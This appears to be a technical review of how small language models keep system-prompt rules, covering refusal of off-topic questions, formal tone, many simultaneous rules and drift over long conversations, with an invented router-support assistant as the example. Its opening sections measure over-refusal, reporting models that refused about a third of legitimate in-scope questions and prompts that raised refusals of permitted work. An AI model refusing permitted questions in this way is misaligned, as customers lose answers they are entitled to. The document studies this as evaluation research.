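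| | *H* | *FA* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*FA*) | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Stricter prompt | 97% | 25% | 1.88 | −0.67 | 2.56 | −0.60 |

The stricter prompt barely changed *d′* and moved only the threshold for refusing. If refusals of off-topic questions had risen to 97% while refusals of in-scope questions stayed at 10%, *d′* would have risen to 3.16, which would have been a real improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart.

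If *R* is the single off-topic refusal rate, the lost in-scope answers lower the harmonic-mean score from 90.0 to 84.6 in this example. But a low score can mean either that a model separates topics badly or that its threshold is poorly placed. An assistant that refused half of all questions at random would score 50, higher than five of the ten models in the OffTopicEval results above. Applying the formulas to the rates for in-scope and plain off-topic questions distinguishes these cases.

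| Model | Score | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, thinking off | 17.40 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 48.56 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Ministral 8B | 50.47 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.84 | 1.93 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-3 4B, thinking off | 50.92 | 2.41 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3 4B, separate thinking model | 78.74 | 2.64 | −0.09 |
| Qwen-3 8B, thinking off | 79.28 | 3.46 | −0.58 |
| Qwen-3 8B, thinking on | 42.12 | 2.06 | 1.09 |

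Phi-4-mini scores twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B, but its refusals barely depend on whether a question is in scope. It refused 35% of plain off-topic questions and 33% of in-scope ones. Llama rarely refused, but the questions it did refuse were much more likely to be off-topic. Like Phi-4-mini, Qwen-3 1.7B refused both kinds of question at nearly the same rate (18.5% and 18.4%).

On plain questions, the two 4B Qwen models differ mainly in threshold, with the thinking model refusing more of everything. Turning on thinking in the 8B Qwen model raised its threshold and also greatly reduced its ability to separate topics. The threshold and separation values are approximate because they pool 21 assistants and assume two bell curves of equal width. A *z* value based on a very low rate is also unstable, and Llama's false-alarm rate comes from about five refusals in 1,050 questions.

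The best threshold depends on what customers ask and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a support page receives 950 in-scope questions and 50 plain off-topic ones. At its OffTopicEval rates, Ministral 8B would refuse 238 legitimate questions and answer 15 off-topic ones. Llama 3.1 8B would refuse about 5 and answer 37. Llama's score is less than half of Ministral's, but it would make 42 mistakes instead of 253. A company would prefer Llama if off-topic answers were merely embarrassing, but might not if each one brought legal trouble.

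### What a system prompt changes

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth looked for the pattern in the worked example. They tested 13 models, four of them small, to see whether system prompts make a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or only more willing to refuse.

The researchers wrote 72 system prompts. Each gave the model one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, at one of three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might only tell the model to avoid helping with unsafe requests. An explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest also included instructions for doubtful cases. Ten of the 13 models received the same 850 requests under every prompt, 600 unsafe and 250 safe. The other three, all commercial flagships, received only 28 to 30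 because of the cost.

The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared values, which range from 0 to 1. Each is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on *d′* | Effect on *c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority in the prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

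The choice of model mattered most for both the threshold (*c*) and sensitivity (*d′*). Changing the prompt mainly moved the threshold. Average *c* was 0.553 for prompts that put answering first and 0.302 for those that put refusing first, and it was lower with the refusing-first prompts for all 13 models. As prompts became clearer, *c* fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Excluding the three flagships with few requests made the contrast stronger.

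Among the small models, *d′* was 2.82 for Gemma 4 12B, 2.11 for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 1.82 for Qwen 2 7B and 1.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size again did not reliably predict *d′*, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning scored only 0.98 on the same requests.

The measurements depend on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth treated a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal, even when the request was unsafe and the reply sensible. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the replies without seeing the requests. After further automated checks of disputed cases, the final labels agreed with one human rater on 72 of 105 replies, including 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals. All 105 replies came from the flagship models, so this comparison doesn't cover the small models.

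### From unsafe requests to off-topic ones

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested only safety, so applying their result to topical scope is an inference, and the result may not carry over completely. A model learns from training which requests are dangerous, and the system prompt mostly affects how it responds to them. But training could not have taught it that a particular company doesn't want to discuss competitors' routers. The prompt has to supply that boundary, so describing it better might also improve *d′*.

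Lei and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that allows a rough check. They divided each system prompt into eight parts and gave the models only the first part, then the first two, and so on. In the BankHelper prompt, the first four parts contain the introduction, the role, and the lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour. The next two contain defences against manipulation and the sentence for declining requests, and the last two contain examples and a summary. Phi-4 was the only small model in the experiment, and the *d′* and *c* values below are calculated from its rates.

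| Parts of the prompt included | In-scope refused | Plain off-topic refused | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 4.10% | 44.36% | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| First four | 2.48% | 54.38% | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| First six | 11.71% | 86.83% | 2.31 | 0.04 |
| All eight | 9.84% | 83.86% | 2.28 | 0.15 |

Describing the assistant's scope in more detail seems to have helped Phi-4 separate in-scope from out-of-scope topics without changing its threshold. Adding the defences and the ready-made refusal then made it refuse more questions of both kinds, much like the stricter sentence in the router example. This is weak evidence from one model. With the full prompt, Phi-4 accepted 90.16% of in-scope questions here but 95.14% in the main results. That difference alone would raise *d′* from 2.28 to about 2.6, so the rise from 1.60 to 2.07 could be partly noise. The drop in *c* from 0.93 to 0.04 is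 too large for noise of that size to explain.

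## How well do small models keep a tone and several rules at once?

A reply from the router assistant can stay on topic and still be chatty or too long. The company has to decide what "formal" means before it can test for the formal tone in its second rule.

### Making a tone rule testable

One approach is to replace the tone with features that code can count. Besides exclamation marks, the router company might ban contractions, emoji and a list of casual words such as "hey" and "awesome". This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

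The other approach is a rubric, a short scoring guide for human readers or for a judge model (a language model that decides whether a reply satisfies a rule). A rubric for the assistant might look like this:

- 2: The company could print the reply in its manual without changing the wording.
- 1: The reply is polite and neutral but contains a conversational phrase or two.
- 0: The reply contains slang, jokes or chatty remarks.

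If scores of 1 and 2 count as passes, the two approaches disagree on some replies, as these invented examples show.

| Reply | Countable features | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hold the reset button for ten seconds." | Pass | Pass |
| "Yeah, just jam a paperclip in the back and you are golden." | Pass | Fail |
| "The status page displays 'Can't connect' until the restart is complete." | Fail | Pass |

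The paperclip reply passes the code check because no list of casual words is complete. The status-page reply fails it only because it quotes a message that contains a contraction. A rubric handles both replies correctly, but the result depends on who applies it. Two readers may score "No problem at all" differently, and either could overlook a contraction that code would catch. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), judge models marked a rule as violated less often when they were given all 57 rules than when they were given that rule alone.

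Neither approach measures whether the reply is useful. "Please consult the manual" is formal and short, but it doesn't help the user. If a model becomes more formal by leaving out information, both tests will show only the improvement in tone.

### What a formal tone costs

Small models seem to leave things out. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. The models answered each question with and without an added instruction about style. GPT-4o then saw the two answers side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows how much the instruction changed the average rating.

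| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional tone: strictly formal, with no exclamation marks, casual language or informal expressions | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No preamble: no greeting or opener such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedging: no definite claims, and words such as "may" or "could" instead | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language: everyday words and short sentences, with no jargon or acronyms | −33.1% | −50.1% |

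Answers without a style instruction averaged about 9 out of 10 in the study's main experiment, so a loss of 12.6% would be roughly one point. The plain-language figures are the hardest to interpret, because avoiding jargon partly means giving a less technical answer. Even so, Qwen's answers shrank from 436 words to 145, which is more than avoiding jargon should require.

The professional-tone instruction is almost the same as the router company's second rule, but the questions called for long explanations, and the router assistant is limited to 120 words. Under that instruction, Qwen's answers were 148 words shorter on average, a drop larger than the assistant's entire limit. The company needs to know whether a formal reply omits a step or a warning, and a comprehensiveness rating doesn't measure that directly.

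The study also doesn't show how often the models kept the requested tone, because nobody checked the answers for formality. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured compliance only in a separate experiment with eight bans on punctuation, lists or particular words. Llama complied in 93.7% of answers and Qwen in 95.6%. Llama did worst on the colon ban, at 65.8%, because it kept writing headings like "Step 1:". Both experiments put the instruction in the user's message, so the results may differ for a rule in a system prompt.

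Tests of the bans also provide the evidence that answers lost real content. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were constrained, scored the constrained answers 27.0% lower on comprehensiveness for Llama and 46.9% lower for Qwen. In a smaller sample that also included a Mistral model, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unconstrained answer and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained one.

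A company that scores answers one at a time could easily miss a loss like this. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers individually, the bans lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it compared answers side by side, the loss was 23.4%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the side-by-side prompt covered different qualities and required the judge to use the whole scale. Still, a judge given only the formal reply can't check it for content the model would otherwise have included.

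### Why the answers shrink

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the problem a planning failure. In their account, instruction tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers, such as a friendly opener followed by headings and a numbered list. When an instruction blocks part of the template, the model switches to a short summary, even though it could write a full answer in the required style. Their three pieces of evidence all come from the bans, not the tone instructions.

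In one experiment, the models first answered freely and then rewrote their answers without commas, or without the word "the". Llama's rewritten answers were 96% as long as its unconstrained ones, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. So both models can write longer answers under these bans. But the rewriting prompt also told the models to stay comprehensive, and the single-step prompt did not. Some of the added length may come from that instruction, which a developer could add to the system prompt.

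The researchers also used a linear predictor to estimate the length of each answer from the model's internal activations before the model began writing. It explained 75% of the variation in length for Llama and 93% for Qwen. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each question appeared both with and without a ban, and the bans made answers much shorter. The predictor could therefore do well just by detecting whether the prompt contained a ban.

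The base versions of the models did not show the same losses. The bans lowered the base Llama model's ratings by 8% and raised the base Qwen model's by 7%. This supports the view that instruction tuning causes the losses, though the base models' answers were rated only about 6 out of 10 without the bans, so their ratings had less room to fall.

### The arithmetic of several rules

The formal tone is only one of the assistant's five rules. Suppose that each of *k* rules holds in a share *p* of replies, and that whether a reply breaks one rule is independent of whether it breaks the others. The share of replies that keep every rule is then

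*P*(all *k* rules hold) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵏ

| Each rule holds in | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of replies | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% of replies | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 90% of replies | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

A company that wants 95% of replies to keep all five rules would therefore need each rule to hold about 99% of the time.

In practice, violations of different rules may not be independent. Suppose each of the five router rules holds in 97% of replies. If the same 3% of replies break all five rules, 97% of replies follow every rule. If no reply breaks more than one rule, only 85% do. Independent violations would give 85.9%, close to the worst case. The company can't tell from the separate rule scores where its assistant falls in this range, so it also has to measure how many replies follow all five rules.

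A rule that applies only sometimes should be scored on just the cases where it applies. If the manual has no answer for one question in ten and the assistant forgets the referral in half of those cases, it breaks the fifth rule in only 5% of all replies. It would then score 95% on that rule across all replies, despite following it in only half the cases where it applies.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the developer adds rules. Experiments with longer lists show that it usually falls.

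### From one rule to twenty and beyond

In early 2025, Mu and colleagues published the Monkey Island stress test, an early demonstration of how models handle many rules at once. They added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required specific text in a specific situation. Prepared user messages triggered the rules one at a time, and code checked the replies. A conversation passed only if the model got every rule right. They ran 100 conversations for each number of rules on five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. None of the five is known to be small in the sense used here. The models handled a few rules reasonably well, but all their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

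A model can follow each rule fairly well and still have a pass rate near zero. If it handled each trigger correctly 86% of the time, it would pass only about 5% of conversations with 20 rules. The test also can't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of longer conversations, because each rule had its own turn.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, avoided that problem by applying all the rules to a single reply. She combined 1 to 12 rules from a pool of 36 types, such as avoiding a given letter or writing an exact number of sentences, and checked them with code. Averaged over 15 models, the share of individual rules kept was close to

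72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each additional rule cut the success rate on every rule by about 8%. Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest model, kept 56.2% of rules when it had one, 41.2% when it had eight and 36.3% when it had twelve. GPT-5.5 kept 98.4%, 80.2% and 53.0%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary policies, because many of the rules were closer to word puzzles. Tone was not among them, since code cannot check it.

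With eight rules, the models kept 40.7% of individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of replies. The formula *p*ᵏ gives only 0.407⁸, or about 0.08%. Part of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging gives about 1.5%. Some combinations also contained easier rules than others.

Another reason is that failures came in clusters. Over all the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 42.1% of individual rules and every rule in 39.4% of replies, so most of its replies either kept every rule or failed badly. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on achievable tasks were refusals, which tend to break many rules at once. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between two rules was only 0.067, but she took the median model for each pair of rules, which hides the models whose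 failures cluster. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of a reply, such as its number of sentences.

The type of rule also mattered. The models obeyed a ban on a particular word in 89.7% of checks but wrote the required number of sentences in only 54%. As more rules were added, compliance with rules about structure fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. The router company's ban on exclamation marks is like the word ban. Its 120-word limit requires the model to track length, although an upper limit is easier to meet than an exact count.

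In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were equally simple and unrelated to each other. GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text had the highest density of words to replace, it could follow only 18 or 19.

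A model that gets 95% of individual replacements right may still be unable to follow a policy with 38 rules. If errors were independent, it would get all 38 replacements in a text right only 14% of the time. Rules such as "keep a formal tone" also require more judgement than swapping words.

Accuracy declines differently from model to model as instructions are added. Kutomanov describes an earlier benchmark, IFScale, in which models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly, some declined steadily, and others lost most of their accuracy early. A good result with five rules therefore doesn't reliably predict the result with fifty.

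*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that the placement of a long list of rules had no consistent effect on adherence. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. None of the five models tested is known to be small.

### Scores for rules, replies and conversations

In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the most direct figures for small models. They adapted 500 system messages from real use and wrote a five-turn conversation for each. The rules covered style and format as well as what the model should do and say, and an average of 2.38 rules applied to each user message. GPT-4o judged the replies against human-written checklists, and its judgements matched human ones more than 94% of the time.

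The benchmark gives three scores:

- The constraint score is the average share of applicable rules that a reply keeps.
- The instruction score is the share of replies that keep every applicable rule.
- The session score is the share of turns completed before the first violation, averaged over conversations.

Suppose two rules apply in each turn of a five-turn conversation with the router assistant, and the only violation is one exclamation mark in the third reply. The assistant passes nine of the ten rule checks, so its constraint score is 90%. Four of the five replies follow both rules, so its instruction score is 80%. Its session score is 40% because only the two turns before the violation count, even though the last two replies also follow both rules.

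The table shows the results for three small models and GPT-4o. The last column is *p*ᵏ, with the constraint score as *p* and 2.38 as *k*.

| Model | Constraint score | Instruction score | Session score | Instruction score predicted by *p*ᵏ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 46.9% | 24.9% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.2% | 44.0% | 25.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47.0% | 26.9% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
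| GPT-4o (not small) | 87.1% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 72.0% |

Fewer than half of the small models' replies kept every rule, even though only two or three rules usually applied. The models date from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

All four models did better than the formula predicts. This is partly because the number of rules varied between messages, and messages with one rule raise the average more than messages with four lower it. Violations probably also clustered in difficult messages. The session scores show a similar pattern. If every turn had the same independent 46.9% chance of a clean reply, Llama's session score would be about 17% instead of 24.9%. Either some conversations were easier throughout, or early turns went better than later ones.

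### When rules pull in different directions

In all these tests, the formula predicted more failures than occurred. It can also predict too few, as in Liu and colleagues' study of combined policies. The five models tested on each requirement separately rarely failed one. Combined requests contained between two and three requirements on average, so if failures were independent, error rates would be about 6% to 10%. But even the best model got about 16% of the combined requests wrong.

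The number of requirements doesn't explain this. Across the study, requests involving two policy clauses had an error rate of 31.36%, and those involving three had 31.09%. The difficulty seems to come from clauses that require different things of the same reply. Liu and colleagues sorted the requests into four patterns:

- Scope restriction: answer the permitted part of a request and leave out the rest.
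- Prerequisite: ask for or check something before giving the answer.
- Selective disclosure: reveal some details and withhold others.
- Workflow transfer: hand the request over instead of continuing.

The prerequisite pattern was the hardest for seven of the nine models in the full test. The other two, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did even worse on workflow transfer. All nine did worse on the prerequisite pattern than on scope restriction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made errors on 35.75% of prerequisite requests and 21.15% of scope requests.

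Suppose the router company adds a rule that the assistant must ask for the model number before giving any reset instructions. The assistant might ask for the number and then, in the same reply, explain how to reset the most popular model. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of mistake, with an error rate of 55.2% when they designed a request to tempt a model into answering before the condition was met.

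The researchers designed the requests to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary customers would see an error. In a comparison on two models, the error rate was 31.94% with requests aimed at particular weaknesses and 10.69% with more general requests about the same combinations of clauses. The judge model also missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample of replies, so the true rates on these requests are probably higher. A developer of a small model can copy the method by writing requests that trigger two rules at once, such as a reset question from a customer who hasn't given a model number, and checking each reply against a list of what it must include and leave out.

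## Does adherence fall as a conversation gets longer?

A customer whose router keeps disconnecting may exchange a dozen messages with the assistant. The company's rules stay at the top of the model's input while text builds up between them and the next reply. Most of the rates in the previous sections come from single replies, so they can't show whether an assistant follows the rules less closely as a conversation gets longer.

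### Two chatbots and a probe question

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, devised an early protocol for measuring drift:

1. Two copies of the same model receive different system prompts. One copy plays the user, and the other is under test. For example, the copy under test must always reply in French, and the other must always respond with joy.
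2. The copies talk to each other for eight rounds, starting from a prepared question such as one about celebrity culture.
3. The researchers return to each round of the finished conversation, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question, and have the model answer again. In the French example, the probe asks what to do in London as a tourist.
4. Code gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Here the score is a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French.

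The probe is the same in every round, so a lower score in round eight can't come from a harder question. The answer to the probe is never added to the conversation, so probing doesn't change it.

The benchmark's 100 system prompts cover languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts on Llama 2 70B, which is not a small model. Its average score fell over the eight rounds, and it gradually took on the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. A customer who writes casually might pull the router assistant away from its formal tone in the same way, although the study had no human users.

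### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Attention has a technical meaning here. Before a language model produces a token, each of its many attention heads assigns a weight to every token so far. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

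π(*t*) = α*ₜ*,₁ + α*ₜ*,₂ + … + α*ₜ*,ₛ

Here *t* is the current position in the text, *s* is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and α*ₜ*,ᵢ is the weight on token *i*.

If a head spread its attention evenly, π(*t*) would be *s*/*t*. A 200-token prompt would get 20% of the attention at token 1,000 and 5% at token 4,000, and its share would shrink a little with every token. Li and colleagues tracked one head of Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations and found instead that the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. Their proposed mathematical explanation uses a simplified model, in which the model's own tokens stay within a narrow region of its internal space and the user's tokens widen that region.

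Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only that adherence and attention decline together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. Even that evidence is indirect, because they measured drift on the 70B model and attention on a single head of the 7B model. Increasing the attention artificially and checking whether adherence recovers is a better test of the cause. They tried this with a method called split-softmax, which the next section covers along with other remedies.

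### Fifty turns

Newer small models also follow rules less well as a conversation gets longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The simulated users are 200 invented people who each ask 50 questions about their day. The rules come from real chatbot conversations and include avoiding all pronouns and being snarky in every reply. Canaverde and colleagues kept only rules that models rarely satisfy without being told to. A judge model checked every reply, and a reply passed only if it satisfied all the rules in force.

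The conversations follow five regimes:

- Single: the first message gives one rule for the whole conversation.
- Tuples: the first message gives three rules for the whole conversation.
- Replace: a new rule replaces the old one every five or ten turns.
- Add: a new rule joins the old ones every five or ten turns, up to a maximum of three.
- Everything: rules are added or replaced at random points.

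The table shows the percentage-point drop in the share of passing replies from the first turn to the fiftieth. For Replace and Add, it gives the ten-turn version.

| Regime | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Average of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 12.5 | 54.5 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| Tuples | 28.5 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Replace | 23.0 | 44.5 | 14.5 | 22.7 |
| Add | 71.5 | 93.5 | 81.0 | 65.4 |
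| Everything | 34.0 | 48.0 | 27.0 | 27.2 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11% for a single rule, less than half the average of 26.1 points. The 11% figure seems to describe Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, which lost 10.5 points. The abstract's other figures, 40% for accumulating rules and 9% for random changes, also match Gemini's results, though the paper doesn't explain the choice. A developer of a small model should therefore not treat 11% as typical.

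Model size again predicts little about how far adherence falls. On a single rule, Qwen3 4B's adherence fell less than a quarter as much as Gemma 3 4B's, and less than that of Llama 3.3 70B, which fell 30 points. A small drop doesn't prove good adherence, though, because a model that starts with low adherence has less room to fall.

The drops in the Add regime are large partly because the models had one rule to follow at the first turn and three at the last. Gemma 3 4B's adherence fell by 93.5 points, so at most 6.5% of its final replies satisfied all three. The number of rules doesn't explain the whole drop, because models with three rules in force did worse on average if the rules had arrived one at a time than if all three had been there from the start.

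When a new rule replaced an old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, so a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following a rule it has just received. This fits the earlier finding by Laddha and colleagues that Qwen 3 usually follows the later of two conflicting messages. After the rule change, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first turn, which suggests that the accumulated conversation affects accuracy as well as the distance from the rule.

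Some of the decline could have occurred because the model no longer saw the rules. When a conversation grew too long for a model to read at once, the researchers used a sliding window, which leaves out the oldest turns. In the Single and Tuples regimes, those turns contain the rules. This was probably rare for Gemma 3 4B, because its Single conversations averaged about 27,000 tokens and most of the models tested can read at least 128,000. In the Everything regime, accuracy still fell by 27.2 points on average, although the rules in force were always within the last 15 turns. A company that gives its model a shorter window to save memory should check that its software never cuts off the system prompt.

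The Single and Tuples regimes are most like the router assistant, whose rules appear once and never change. The main difference is that SEQUOR puts its rules in the user's first message, so its figures may not carry over exactly to a system prompt.

### Eight turns with changing rules

Adherence can also fall much faster. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and code checked every reply. The table shows the share of active rules that the model followed at each turn.

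| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules followed | 88.7% | 84.2% | 80.3% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 68.1% | 65.3% |

The model's adherence fell 4.5 points between the first and second turns and about 3 points per turn from the third turn on. It was still falling at the eighth turn.

These figures are shares of individual rules followed, so the share of fully compliant replies was probably lower. The model followed every current rule at every turn, without also following a withdrawn one, in only 27.5% of conversations.

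The effects of more rules and more turns are hard to separate here too, because each conversation starts with one or two rules and can build up to three. In Vasileva's experiments, each additional rule cut the success rate on every rule by about 8%. If that figure applied here, going from one rule to three would lower the success rate from 88.7% to about 75%, a drop that accounts for somewhat more than half of the total decline. This estimate is close to an upper limit, because many conversations start with two rules and not all of them reach three. The later turns also come only from the longer conversations, which may differ from the rest.

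The model kept following rules after the user withdrew them in 11% of cases. A user might drop a request for bullet points and still get them. Ordinary replies satisfied these rules less than 5% of the time, so chance explains less than half of these cases. The rate stayed between 9% and 13% throughout the conversations, so this problem did not get worse with length.

When Varshney and Yadav told Llama 3.1 8B to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply, its list was correct in only 0.3% of turns, and its average adherence fell from 79.3% to 58.7%. The next section covers their remedy, which was to train models to keep such lists and obey them.

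### The finding that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, came to a more reassuring conclusion: drift settles at a stable level and doesn't keep growing. They did not count broken rules. At each turn, they compared the model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

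*Dₜ* = Σ *qₜ*(*y*) × ln[*qₜ*(*y*) / *pₜ*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible tokens *y*. The tested model gives each token the probability *qₜ*(*y*), and GPT-4.1 gives it *pₜ*(*y*). Suppose a reply can start only with "I" or "To", and GPT-4.1 gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the tested model gives the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it gives 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.51. If it gives 10% to "I" and 90% to "To", the divergence is about 1.76.

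Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

*Dₜ*₊₁ = *Dₜ* + *gₜ*(*Dₜ*) + *ηₜ* − *δₜ*

The term *gₜ*(*Dₜ*) is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence. Random variation is *ηₜ*, and *δₜ* is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

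*Dₜ*₊₁ − *Dₜ* = *a* + *b* × *Dₜ*

Setting the left side to zero gives an equilibrium of −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432, so the estimated equilibrium is 29.202 / 1.432, or about 20.4. Divergence tends to fall when it is above that level and rise when it is below.

The data come from two kinds of conversation. In one, the model rewrites a passage over eight turns and must always use three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user keeps asking for a more conversational style and then for personal anecdotes. In the other, the model plays a shop or airline customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In the customer conversations, divergence averaged 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.8 for Qwen2 7B, and stayed within a fairly narrow range for both. The paper gives no equilibrium estimate for Qwen2 7B.

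Adherence can remain stable throughout a conversation and still be poor. A judge model rated how well the simulated customers stuck to their goals and profiles on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B both averaged between 2.8 and 2.9.

The fitted lines are also weaker evidence of an equilibrium than they seem. If the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with no force pulling it back, an unusually high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. The slopes without reminders were −0.957 for GPT-4.1 itself and −1.049 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even a slow rise would produce a slope near −1 if the random variation were large enough to hide it, and −*a*/*b* would still give an "equilibrium". With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −2.444, which, taken literally, means each swing away from the equilibrium is larger than the last.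 The better evidence is that the divergence didn't climb over these short conversations.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because they use different measures. KL divergence covers all of a model's token probabilities, while an adherence rate depends on whether a reply breaks particular rules. If the router assistant's replies grew from 115 words to 125, its token probabilities might hardly change, but every reply would break the 120-word limit. KL divergence also depends on the reference model. If GPT-4.1 and the tested model drifted in the same direction, the distance between them would stay the same.

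The experiments also differ in length. Gemma 3 4B dropped 54.5 points over 50 turns, an average of about 1.1 points per turn, or roughly 8 points over the first eight turns. The same calculation gives less than 2 points for Qwen3 4B. An experiment of eight or ten turns could easily miss declines that small. But length can't explain the contrast with Varshney and Yadav's results, because they found a 23-point drop within eight turns. Their users kept changing the rules, whereas Dongre and colleagues kept the original goal fixed.

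The customer conversations may also have made it easier for the models to stay on course. When a shop's agent asks which keyboard the customer wants to exchange, the question mentions the goal. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* as a possible reason why their results look so different.

Leins and colleagues had models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The friend's later messages never restated the persona. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's recent behaviour on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. In 200 conversations without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the end of the 28 turns. It dropped about 8 points between the first two ratings and about 2.4 points at each later one, without levelling off. The score also fell in conversations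 with reminders, but more slowly.

None of the four models was small, and an ADHD persona probably differs more from a model's usual manner than a formal tone does. Still, the study shows that a fixed instruction can keep weakening well beyond ten turns, even on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

For a company with written rules, the adherence rate is more relevant than divergence from GPT-4.1. Adherence fell for all three small models that Canaverde and colleagues tested, and for Llama 3.1 8B in Varshney and Yadav's scripted conversations. Stable divergence wouldn't show that an assistant still follows its policy at the tenth turn.

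### What the earlier turns contain

Length alone doesn't determine how far a model drifts. Mu and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to follow system prompts. In each of 504 cases, examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, came before the final request. Half the cases put 5, 10 or 20 examples into a single user message. The other half spread them over several turns, so the conversation already contained assistant responses to the unrelated task.

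Examples spread over several turns generally distracted the model more than examples in one message, and adding more examples made only the multi-turn cases harder. Both formats contain the same kind of material, so the extra text can't be the main cause. The model is probably continuing the pattern of what appear to be its own earlier replies. If the router assistant has already translated three sentences for a customer, it would then be more likely to translate a fourth.

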